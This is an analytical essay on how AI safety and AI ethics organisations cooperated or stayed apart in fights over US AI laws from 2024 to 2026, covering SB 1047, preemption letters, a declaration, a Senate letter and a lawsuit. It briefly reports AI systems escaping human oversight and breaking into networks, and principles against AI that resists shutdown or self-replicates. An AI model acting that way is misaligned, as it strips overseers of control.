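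Of the three splits, only the suffragists' ended with the rival sides merging, so that case alone would make reconciliation seem more likely than it is. Students for a Democratic Society, a leading organisation in the movement against the Vietnam War, broke apart as its members fought over violence. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, fell apart because it had no good way to settle disagreements. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups and reported in 1975 that those that split usually failed. Experts on protest rank infighting among the main internal threats to a movement's success, according to Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023).

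Gamson's result counts only formal splits as conflict, so it leaves out quarrels that groups managed to contain. Failure may also cause splits, since people who are losing look for someone to blame. Kretschmer points out that splits are common in good times too, when there is enough money and enthusiasm to support a new group, but few people notice them because the old group survives. For example, the National Organization for Women lost conservative members early on when it decided to support abortion rights. They founded the Women's Equity Action League, which gave women who disliked that position another way to work for equality, and both organisations carried on.

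A better estimate of how often rival groups reconcile would require a list of rivals drawn up before anyone knew how their disputes would end. The list would have to include pairs that merged, pairs that collapsed and pairs that remained separate, as animal advocates have for more than thirty years.

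## The fights over state AI laws, 2024–2026

Since 2025, AI safety and AI ethics organisations have campaigned together against federal attempts to override ("preempt") state AI laws. Such alliances test whether group identity drives the rivalry. If it does, the groups should keep their distance even when they want the same result, for instance by writing separate letters or leaving the work to others. If they quarrel mainly because they disagree about AI, they should cooperate wherever they agree.

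### What holds a coalition together

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s, and later refined it with Hank Jenkins-Smith, to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. The coalitions he had in mind include legislators, officials, journalists and researchers as well as campaigners. They share beliefs about a policy area and coordinate what they do. Sabatier sorted those beliefs into three levels:

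| Level | What it covers | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep core** | Basic values that a person applies to every subject | Whether future generations count as much as people who are already badly off |
| **Policy core** | The main problems in one policy area, their causes, and who should have the power to act | Whether the gravest danger is losing control of AI or the power of the companies that build it |
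| **Secondary beliefs** | The details of particular rules and budgets | Whether a law should apply to models that cost $50 million to train or only to those that cost $100 million |

People rarely change their deep core beliefs and are slow to change their policy core beliefs, but they will bargain over secondary ones. Sabatier therefore expected a coalition to last only if its members shared policy core beliefs. Groups that share only an immediate interest may work together, but they should drift apart once they have won or lost.

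Safety and ethics groups share some policy core beliefs, above all that AI companies will not regulate themselves well enough, but they disagree about which harms are most serious and what causes them. Sabatier did not say how many policy core beliefs allies must share, so it is easy to fit his framework to almost any outcome afterwards. It is fairer to use the framework to predict that the two communities will be reliable allies on who may regulate AI, but not on what a regulator should do first.

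The framework puts beliefs before loyalty, which makes it a version of the substantive disagreement account. But Sabatier and two colleagues also described a "devil shift", in which people in a policy dispute come to overestimate their opponents' power and malice. This could make a disagreement about AI policy more hostile than it deserves to be, even among people who care little about belonging to a group.

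### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that other states' efforts dealt instead with harmful outputs such as misinformation and discrimination.

The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out the bill's requirements in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and large modifications of those models. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that specified tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

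Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an outside auditor. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

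The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed supporters and opponents of SB 1047 in its April analysis of the bill, and the Assembly committee published another list in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, stated its position in a March letter, *S.B. 1047* (2024), and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stated its own in August in *Statement on SB 1047* (2024).

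| Organisation | Field | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Center for AI Safety Action Fund** | AI safety | Co-sponsor | Without rules, AI could endanger the public and national security |
| **Future of Life Institute** | AI safety | Support (April list) | Companies should not "be grading their own homework" |
| **Encode Justice** | Youth campaign on AI | Co-sponsor | Developers should test and secure the most capable models |
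| **Economic Security California Action** | Economic justice | Co-sponsor | Three companies control access to computing power and large models |
| **SEIU California** | Labour | Support (June list) | None quoted |
| **Latino Community Foundation** | Latino communities | Support (June list) | None quoted |
| **EFF** | Digital rights | Support if amended | Interest in CalCompute |
| **Mozilla** | Open-source software | Asked the governor to pursue alternatives | Serious harm to open-source AI |
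| **AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society** | AI ethics | On neither list | – |
| **Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights** | Civil rights | On neither list | – |

The co-sponsors wanted the bill for different reasons. Economic Security California Action cared about competition and liked a clause barring cloud providers from charging some customers unfairly. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, since hackers could use AI to attack infrastructure. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

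The best-known ethics institutes do not appear on the published lists. Their absence is weak evidence of group loyalty, because the two communities' aims only partly overlapped. Ethics researchers had long wanted outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but the definition of critical harm did not cover discrimination. AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, could reasonably have decided to spend its time on other work.

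Some critics writing in Tech Policy Press thought SB 1047 was too weak. They complained that its final version let the attorney general sue a developer only after a model had caused harm, and compared this to holding an oil company accountable only after a spill. They also feared that legislators would believe SB 1047 "took care of all that" and neglect AI in later sessions, which was a more plausible form of the old complaint about distraction.

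Opposing the bill would have been awkward for ethics groups because all the registered opponents represented business. Some of these opponents made arguments similar to those of the safety community's critics. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated AI technology rather than "its high-risk applications". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill forced developers to "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". Ethics researchers who say similar things generally want stricter rules for existing products, which the trade groups were not asking for.

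A useful comparison is AB 2930, a bill from the same session that required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools every year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, also chaired the Assembly committee that strengthened SB 1047 and called its demands "the bare minimum". Counting the organisations that supported both bills would show how many were willing to go beyond working alongside the other community and support its bill.

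Wiener narrowed SB 1047 in August after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The changes removed a proposed state office for frontier models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, 2024). Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. Both the Chamber of Commerce and many ethics researchers could have agreed with that objection.

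A milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action among its supporters. TechEquity works on housing and labour, so its priorities were quite different from the sponsors'. SB 53 is better evidence of cooperation than a joint campaign against a bill would be, because its supporters had to agree on a text. However, TechEquity does not belong to the research community around FAccT.

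### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing almost any law on AI or automated decisions. This threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and any future version of SB 1047, so both the AI ethics and AI safety communities stood to lose. The moratorium's opponents organised in different ways, as three campaigns show.

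Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter dated 19 May, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which about 140 organisations signed. They included DAIR and Data & Society, as well as two groups from the safety side: Encode, now called Encode AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson. The signatories wrote mostly about hiring, housing, healthcare and policing, but also mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that "we are united" on the moratorium.

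Senators then tied the moratorium to broadband funding. On 25 June the same four organisations signed a second Demand Progress letter with the same title, stating that there was "no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable".

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, sent senators a separate letter on 12 June. More than 50 groups joined it, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. None of the main safety groups signed. The signatories gave civil rights reasons. For example, Colorado, Washington and Virginia require independent tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and six of the seven people then known to have been harmed by a false match were Black.

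The signatory lists suggest that the civil rights organisations were not keeping to themselves, though the June letter can look that way. The Leadership Conference had already signed Demand Progress's letter with Encode and ARI in May, and DAIR, Data & Society and AI Now did not sign the June letter either. The June letter was a parallel letter in which civil rights organisations made the case they knew best, and it doesn't show that they objected to anyone else.

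The third campaign was about children. Common Sense Media, which reviews films and apps for families, led it with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. According to Common Sense Media (2025), 77 organisations supported their letter of 21 May, which warned about sexualised AI companions and social media algorithms. By the end of June, the campaign had support from both AI ethics and AI safety groups, as Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute had each signed one of its letters.

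The safety side did most of the adapting in this campaign. Encode, which had sponsored a bill about mass casualties a year earlier, now argued mainly about teenagers and chatbots. The safety side was the richer partner, unlike the Ogoni in their alliance with Greenpeace, but the public cared more about its partners' issues.

ARI also ran a petition with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, two organisations that campaign against the power of large companies. The petition collected more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks, as ARI's MacKenzie reported in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Running a joint petition takes more coordination than signing someone else's letter, but each partner still gave its own reasons when announcing it.

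On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the moratorium. A compromise that would have shortened it to five years had just collapsed, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted with the majority once it was clear he had lost.

### From the defence bill to the Obernolte–Trahan draft

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress organised another letter on 19 November, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Its signatories included AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, a newer safety group. Congress left preemption out of the bill text it released on 7 December. Four days later, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge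 state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

In the spring of 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, negotiated a bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the moratorium. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, organised a letter on 21 May that urged Trahan to withdraw from the talks. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed, but none of the three ethics institutes did.

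Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a narrower ban than the moratorium. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but could still regulate how people use them. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

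The draft tested the alliance harder because it offered each side something, which might have tempted a group that cared only about its own subject. Safety groups would get federal rules on catastrophic risk, and laws against biased hiring software would apparently survive as rules about use. Carson still called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the ban, partly because states had done more for children and consumers.

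On 18 June, Demand Progress sent congressional leaders a letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), and announced it as *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The signatories included AI Now, Data & Society and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argued that development and use could not be separated in practice. If a state bans models that help build bioweapons, or algorithms that refuse loans because of race, developers have to train them differently. Companies could therefore challenge nearly any state law as a rule about development, and a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before going to court.

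The argument is somewhat overstated. A lender, for instance, can stop using a biased algorithm without retraining it, and a court might see a law requiring this as a rule about use. The argument matters to the rivalry because the same reasoning was used to defend both communities' laws. In May 2025, by contrast, the signatories had mostly listed separate harms under a shared demand.

The campaigners' position had improved by December 2026. Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Trahan had moved from a draft that would preempt state laws to a bill that would leave stronger ones in place. Pressure from both communities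 may have helped, but so may opposition from unions, parents and state officials.

### Who signed with whom

Three ethics institutes (AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society) and four safety groups (Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI) signed the letters as follows:

| Organiser and date | Ethics institutes | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand Progress, 19 May 2025** | DAIR, Data & Society | Encode, ARI |
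| **Leadership Conference, 12 June 2025** | None | None |
| **Demand Progress, 25 June 2025** | DAIR, Data & Society | Encode, ARI |
| **Demand Progress, 19 November 2025** | AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI |
| **Tech Oversight Project, 21 May 2026** | None | Encode, Future of Life Institute |
| **Demand Progress, 18 June 2026** | AI Now, Data & Society | Alliance for Secure AI |

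Members of both communities signed four of the six letters. This contradicts a strict version of the identity explanation, in which ethics groups would refuse to sign alongside safety groups at all. DAIR's signatures are the most striking, because DAIR had published the angry reply to the pause letter in 2023.

However, the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, and its name never appears on the same list as DAIR's. Old resentment or chance could explain this. Organisers usually circulate these letters by email with a short deadline, and an organisation may miss one or prefer to speak for itself. ARI, for example, did not sign the June 2026 letter, although it had just paid for advertisements in Massachusetts against the draft that the letter opposed.

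Demand Progress belongs to neither community, and its letter was mainly about harms that ethics groups already worked on. DAIR could therefore sign it without accepting anything that Gebru had rejected in the 2023 pause letter.

Organisations outside both communities made many of the links between them. Economic Security Project Action and Public Citizen each signed all six letters, and Economic Security Project Action's California branch had sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Such organisations are liaisons in Gould and Fernandez's terms, and a co-authorship network would not show them.

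The safety side's signatures on the six letters came from its campaigners. The Center for AI Safety signed none of them, and neither did research groups such as Redwood Research that had supported SB 1047. Encode is also an unusual safety group. The student Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have used risk-scoring algorithms to decide who stayed in jail before trial, a classic concern of AI ethics. When Encode and DAIR sign the same letter, they therefore differ less than DAIR and a group of alignment researchers would.

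### What a common opponent proves

Groups can block a bill without agreeing on what should replace it. Suppose a safety group wants only laws on catastrophic risk, and an ethics group wants only laws on discrimination. A moratorium on state AI laws would block both kinds, so both groups oppose it, even if each thinks the other's laws are a waste of time.

Some opponents of the moratorium had much less in common with each other than AI safety and AI ethics groups did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Leadership Conference. Their shared opposition does not mean they had settled their differences about civil rights.

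Signing a letter also requires little of an organisation, which does not have to meet the 140 other signatories, share money with them or defend their views. The letters are therefore little evidence of how ethics and safety researchers feel about each other, which is what social identity theory is mainly about. The theory can also explain the cooperation. People who see AI companies and their political allies as the rival group may temporarily count everyone else as being on their own side, and defeating preemption was arguably a superordinate goal.

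Such cooperation is therefore weak evidence against identity explanations. It shows that hostility between the communities was not strong enough to stop their campaign groups from defending shared interests. If the groups had refused to sign together when both stood to lose, that would have been much stronger evidence for identity explanations.

The campaigners may share one positive belief, that federal law should set minimum standards which states can exceed. Demand Progress's signatories asked for a "strong federal floor" in June 2026, and the Tech Oversight Project's signatories asked for much the same. In Sabatier's scheme, a belief about which level of government should have authority is part of the policy core, so it could support a lasting coalition.

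It is less clear that they oppose preemption on principle. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an amendment to SB 53 that stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 and opposed federal preemption, so they seem to favor whichever level of government will pass good rules. That is a sensible strategy, but a strong federal law could divide the coalition if it satisfied one community and overrode the state laws that the other cared about.

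Agreement on what a law should contain would be better evidence of a lasting alliance. Groups from both communities tried to reach such agreement in a September 2026 letter to the Senate.

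## Joint demands on frontier AI in 2026

Organisations that signed the letters against preemption only had to oppose a ban on state laws. Those that joined three documents from 2026 also had to endorse demands about the most advanced AI, and two of the three state outright that it could threaten humanity's existence. An ethics institute that regards extinction from AI as a fantasy could easily sign the letters, but it would have to think harder before signing these documents.

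### A declaration with something for almost everyone

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 4 March. FLI had also written the 2023 pause letter, but this time it looked for partners before there was a text. The participants drafted the principles at several workshops and approved them after a meeting in New Orleans in late January. About 90 people attended, and they didn't know who else was coming until they arrived.

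Writing for FLI, Hardin (2026) lists backers of the pro-human AI declaration in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. They include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the teachers' and actors' unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed. More than 40 organisations supported the declaration at its launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. By 5 December 2026, 313 organisations and 908 people had backed it.

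The principles include all the safety community's main demands. Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and companies must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement or resist shutdown. Other principles cover monopolies, family life, privacy and children. For example, chatbots would have to pass tests before release for whether they make users more suicidal.

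Much of the list also resembles what ethics researchers wrote in their reply to the pause letter. Companies would have to label AI-generated content and describe their systems' abilities honestly. AI should not claim experiences it lacks, which addresses the old complaint that safety advocates encourage people to see a mind behind the text. One principle would bar anyone from using AI as a "liability shield", which turns Timnit Gebru's argument about the collapsing bridge into a legal rule.

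But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, bias or civil rights, the subject on which AI ethics has published most. The preamble does refer to civil liberties, and the principles protect speech, religion and personal data. One likely reason for the omission is the coalition's breadth, since language about racial bias that satisfied an ethics institute might have lost some of the conservatives. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled part of the gap in its own statement, which appears below the declaration. It warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asked governments to protect workers' civil rights. It also objected to the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations, much as ethics researchers do.

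### Who signed from AI ethics

None of the ten organisations Hardin names is an AI ethics institute. This is weak evidence about who was willing to join, because press release writers pick the names most likely to impress.

The most surprising person on Hardin's list is Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and had called the danger of extinction a "ghost story". Raja Chatila, a technology ethicist who had signed the pause letter, also signed, as did Darío Maestro, legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against police surveillance in New York.

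Whittaker may not have changed her mind about extinction. Only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble, and the other signatories agreed only "with the spirit of" the principles. She runs a private messaging service, so she has plenty of reasons to support the principles on data rights, monopolies and regulatory capture. Still, she now publicly supports a document that would prohibit superintelligence, published by the organisation whose earlier letter her allies had attacked. If group loyalty were the main obstacle, she should have been one of the last people to do this.

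The wording that made it easy for Whittaker to sign also makes the declaration a weaker commitment than its list of demands suggests. Signatories have not promised to support any particular bill, and Bannon and Rice can both favour "shared prosperity" while disagreeing about the taxes that might produce it.

FLI also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe, almost as many as the 73% who wanted to protect children from manipulative AI. This seems inconsistent with campaigners' finding that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. The wording probably increased support, since few people would say they want superintelligence before it is safe. Agreeing with a proposal is also much easier than campaigning for it. FLI has the money to try to turn agreement into campaigning, and planned to spend up to $8 million on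 advertisements in five states, more than twice what DAIR received from its founding donors.

### Twenty organisations on catastrophic risk

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on 16 September 2026, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. After AI systems escaped human oversight and broke into computer networks over the summer, the signatories concluded that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

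They made three requests, which they called the minimum for any federal law. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. They also wanted mandatory testing of advanced models by independent evaluators, and a federal floor that leaves states free to pass stricter laws.

At least seven of the 20 organisations come from the safety side, including campaign groups and FAR.AI, which does alignment research. Most of the others work on consumer protection, democracy or children's safety, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, signed as an individual.

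Their signatures are more informative than those on the letters against preemption, because these signatories agreed on which dangers are most serious. In 2023, most of the people who signed a one-sentence statement about extinction from AI were AI researchers and company executives. Three years later, an organisation best known for testing cars and washing machines had accepted a similar statement. Sabatier would place a belief about which dangers are most serious in the policy core, so he would expect this alliance to outlast one formed only to stop a bill.

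Some partners gave up more than others to agree on joint demands. The signatories wrote that whistleblower protections and rules on children's use of chatbots "deserve Congress's attention", but left both out of their minimum demands. Common Sense Media therefore signed a letter in which its own priority, protecting children, was optional. In the campaign against the moratorium a year earlier, the safety groups had been the ones to adapt.

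### What absence from the letter can show

AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) did not sign the September letter. None appears to have publicly explained why, and perhaps nobody asked them.

With a list this short, their absence is less surprising than it looks. About 140 organisations signed the first letter against the moratorium. Suppose the organisers of the September letter had drawn 20 names at random from a pool of that size. The chance of missing five particular organisations would be

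(120/140) × (119/139) × (118/138) × (117/137) × (116/136) ≈ 46%

Organisers don't choose at random. These five know far more about AI than the average campaign group, so an organiser who wanted AI expertise from every side should have been more likely to include at least one of them than a random choice would be. An organiser who had a week to collect names that senators recognise might have called Consumer Reports and then stopped looking.

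The institutes' public positions suggest how they would have answered. EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so it already supported the third request. The ethics community had demanded independent audits, the second request, years before the safety community did. DAIR, at least, would have found the sentence about existential risk harder to accept. In October Gebru was still describing the companies' systems as faulty products with inflated reputations, so DAIR could hardly have signed a letter calling the same systems a plausible threat to humanity.

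### A lawsuit to stop the largest companies

Four nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a San Francisco court to bar five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit) from building or releasing any more AI models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The practices they consider unlawful include trying to build superintelligence and trying to have AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

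Only one of the four plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, is an AI safety group. Public Citizen has campaigned against corporate power since Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and the Heat Initiative works on children's safety online. Yet in their joint complaint, all four warn of a permanent loss of control and describe AI as a product that "could kill us all".

The plaintiffs support this with the executives' own warnings. Ethics researchers had usually dismissed such warnings as advertising, and Public Citizen shares some of that suspicion. In August it had responded to a letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others about AI-enabled cyberattacks with a statement, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, which accused them of fighting the safeguards that would help. But the executives' sincerity matters little in court. If they meant what they said, they are knowingly building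 something dangerous, and if they didn't, they have to explain to a judge why they said it. Critics can therefore use this argument whether they think the warnings are hype or accurate.

The plaintiffs also say that the companies' advancing models have forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This claim is partly a legal formality, because California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and its courts accept that an organisation's diverted resources can count as such a loss. The claim also resembles ethics researchers' complaint about distraction, except that the plaintiffs blame the companies rather than the people who warn about catastrophe.

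A lawsuit is a better test of an alliance than a letter. The plaintiffs have to agree on one legal theory and one remedy, and answer the defendants' motions together, perhaps for years. They may well lose, since a judge could be reluctant to apply a general business law to a question that Congress has avoided. The case would still show that a consumer group and a child-safety group were willing to commit scarce time and credibility to the safety community's central concern.

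Side by side, the three documents look like this:

| | Declaration (March) | Senate letter (September) | Lawsuit (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who led or published it** | FLI | Americans for Responsible Innovation published it | Four nonprofits acting together |
| **Main demand** | Human control of AI, with no superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Binding federal standards and independent tests | A court order against new models |
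| **Who joined the safety groups** | Unions, churches, conservatives and progressives | Consumer, democracy and children's groups | Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative |
| **AI ethics participation** | Whittaker, Chatila and other individuals | None of the five best-known institutes | None of the five |
| **What joining commits them to** | The spirit of the principles | Three requests to Congress | A joint case |

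The commitments become firmer from left to right, and the coalition shrinks from 313 organisations to 20 and then to four. Few organisations can afford a lawsuit, so the same pattern would appear in almost any field and is weak evidence about AI ethics in particular.

### What ethics organisations asked for instead

The leading ethics institutes pursued a different agenda in 2026. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarises her 11 June testimony as being about the risks the AI industry poses to the American economy and public, whether or not AI investment is a bubble. That month, another AI Now researcher testified to a House subcommittee about protecting workers. In December 2025, the institute had brought local organisers together to discuss how to stop data centres from expanding. After the midterm elections,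 its staff commented on voters' rejection of data centres and on OpenAI's political influence.

West focused on the industry, while the September letter was about the models. This is the old disagreement about whether harm comes from an AI system or from the institutions behind it, and in 2026 it shaped which committees people testified before and which laws they wanted. Someone who thinks AI companies have too much power may see safety standards for their newest models as a minor reform that leaves the companies just as powerful.

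The two agendas can still lead to the same demand. A safety group that wants to slow the training of powerful models and residents who worry about their electricity bills both have reason to oppose a new data centre. Neither has to accept the other's reasons, and Stix and Maas thought the two communities could cooperate on this basis. The September letter contains no demand for limits on data centres, although they would arguably slow the companies down more than an audit would.

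Ethics organisations had an earlier joint platform of their own. In July 2025 AI Now announced the People's AI Action Plan, a response to President Trump's industry-friendly plan for AI. AI Now lists Data & Society, DAIR, Color Of Change and the Climate Justice Alliance among the signatories. Demand Progress's education fund also signed it, and its campaigning arm signed the Senate letter fourteen months later. ConsumerAffairs's coverage of the plan quoted J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, who called Trump's directive a "giveaway to Big Tech".

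Public Citizen therefore works with both sides, as do other groups. In 2025 AI Now and EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation*, about chatbots that present themselves as therapists. So did Common Sense Media, Issue One, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, which all later signed the letter to the Senate. AI Now is clearly willing to work with these four, which make up a fifth of the letter's organisations, so if it chose not to sign, the reason was the text or the other signatories.

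### Criticism of the alliances

Some of the sharpest criticism of the safety community's allies in 2026 concerned their ties to AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. Ethics researchers have made both criticisms for years. But Williams is writing for people who want to stop the industry because superintelligence is dangerous, so the essay makes these criticisms without sharing the ethics community's doubts about extinction risk.

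FLI does something similar in its preamble, where it condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In 2023 the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers had put FLI itself in that group. Either FLI had changed or the description had been unfair, and ethics researchers who believe FLI changed might reasonably ask how sincere the change is. FLI would have reason enough to keep its distance from transhumanism if it wanted the support of churches and unions, whatever its staff think in private.

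A more practical objection also applies, especially to the declaration. To many ethics researchers, Bannon is a political opponent on immigration, race and policing, the areas in which they study AI's harms. A researcher who refuses to sign alongside Bannon may have no quarrel with Yoshua Bengio, whose name is next to his. As the safety community gains allies on the right, a missing signature becomes weaker evidence of what a researcher thinks of AI safety.

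### Two readings

One interpretation is that safety groups found new partners while the two research communities stayed apart, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The September letter and the lawsuit list consumer and child-safety groups but no ethics institute, and none of the three documents includes a demand about discrimination. Van Dyke and Amos's work on coalitions would also predict this, since Consumer Reports has leaders who can commit the organization to a position.

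The other reading is that the old division matters less in politics than it used to. Public Citizen can both demand rules against algorithmic bias and sue over superintelligence. Its aims for federal law include civil rights protections in housing, hiring and education, as well as safety requirements and liability for AI developers. Even the labels have started to blur. In October 2026, a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates that it would oppose them unless they committed to regulating AI safety, and *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) presented this as a story about progressives.

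I think the first reading describes the researchers better and the second describes the campaigners, and the two are compatible. Most of the organisations that make the second reading plausible never belonged to either community, so they had no quarrel to give up, and their behaviour can't show that anyone has reconciled. But because of them, a senator's staff now hear both sets of concerns from the same lobbyist, which was much less common in 2023.

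The gap could also come from the wording of one sentence. Ethics institutes signed Demand Progress's letters, which justified a shared demand by listing present harms, but not the September letter, which cited existential risk to justify several demands they support. Someone could test this by circulating the same three requests without the sentence about existential risk. If AI Now and DAIR signed, the disagreement about extinction would have been what kept them away. If they still refused with FLI among the signatories, loyalty or distrust would be a better explanation. The organisers would have to ask both institutes directly, so that nobody could attribute a missing name to an unanswered email.

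Safety groups could face the same test in reverse. None of the 2026 documents required them to support a law against biased hiring software or defend one in court. Democrats have won back control of Congress and want to regulate AI, so a bill that covers both discrimination and frontier models is now easier to imagine. If its sponsors have to drop half of it to win votes, each community will have to decide whether to defend the other's half.
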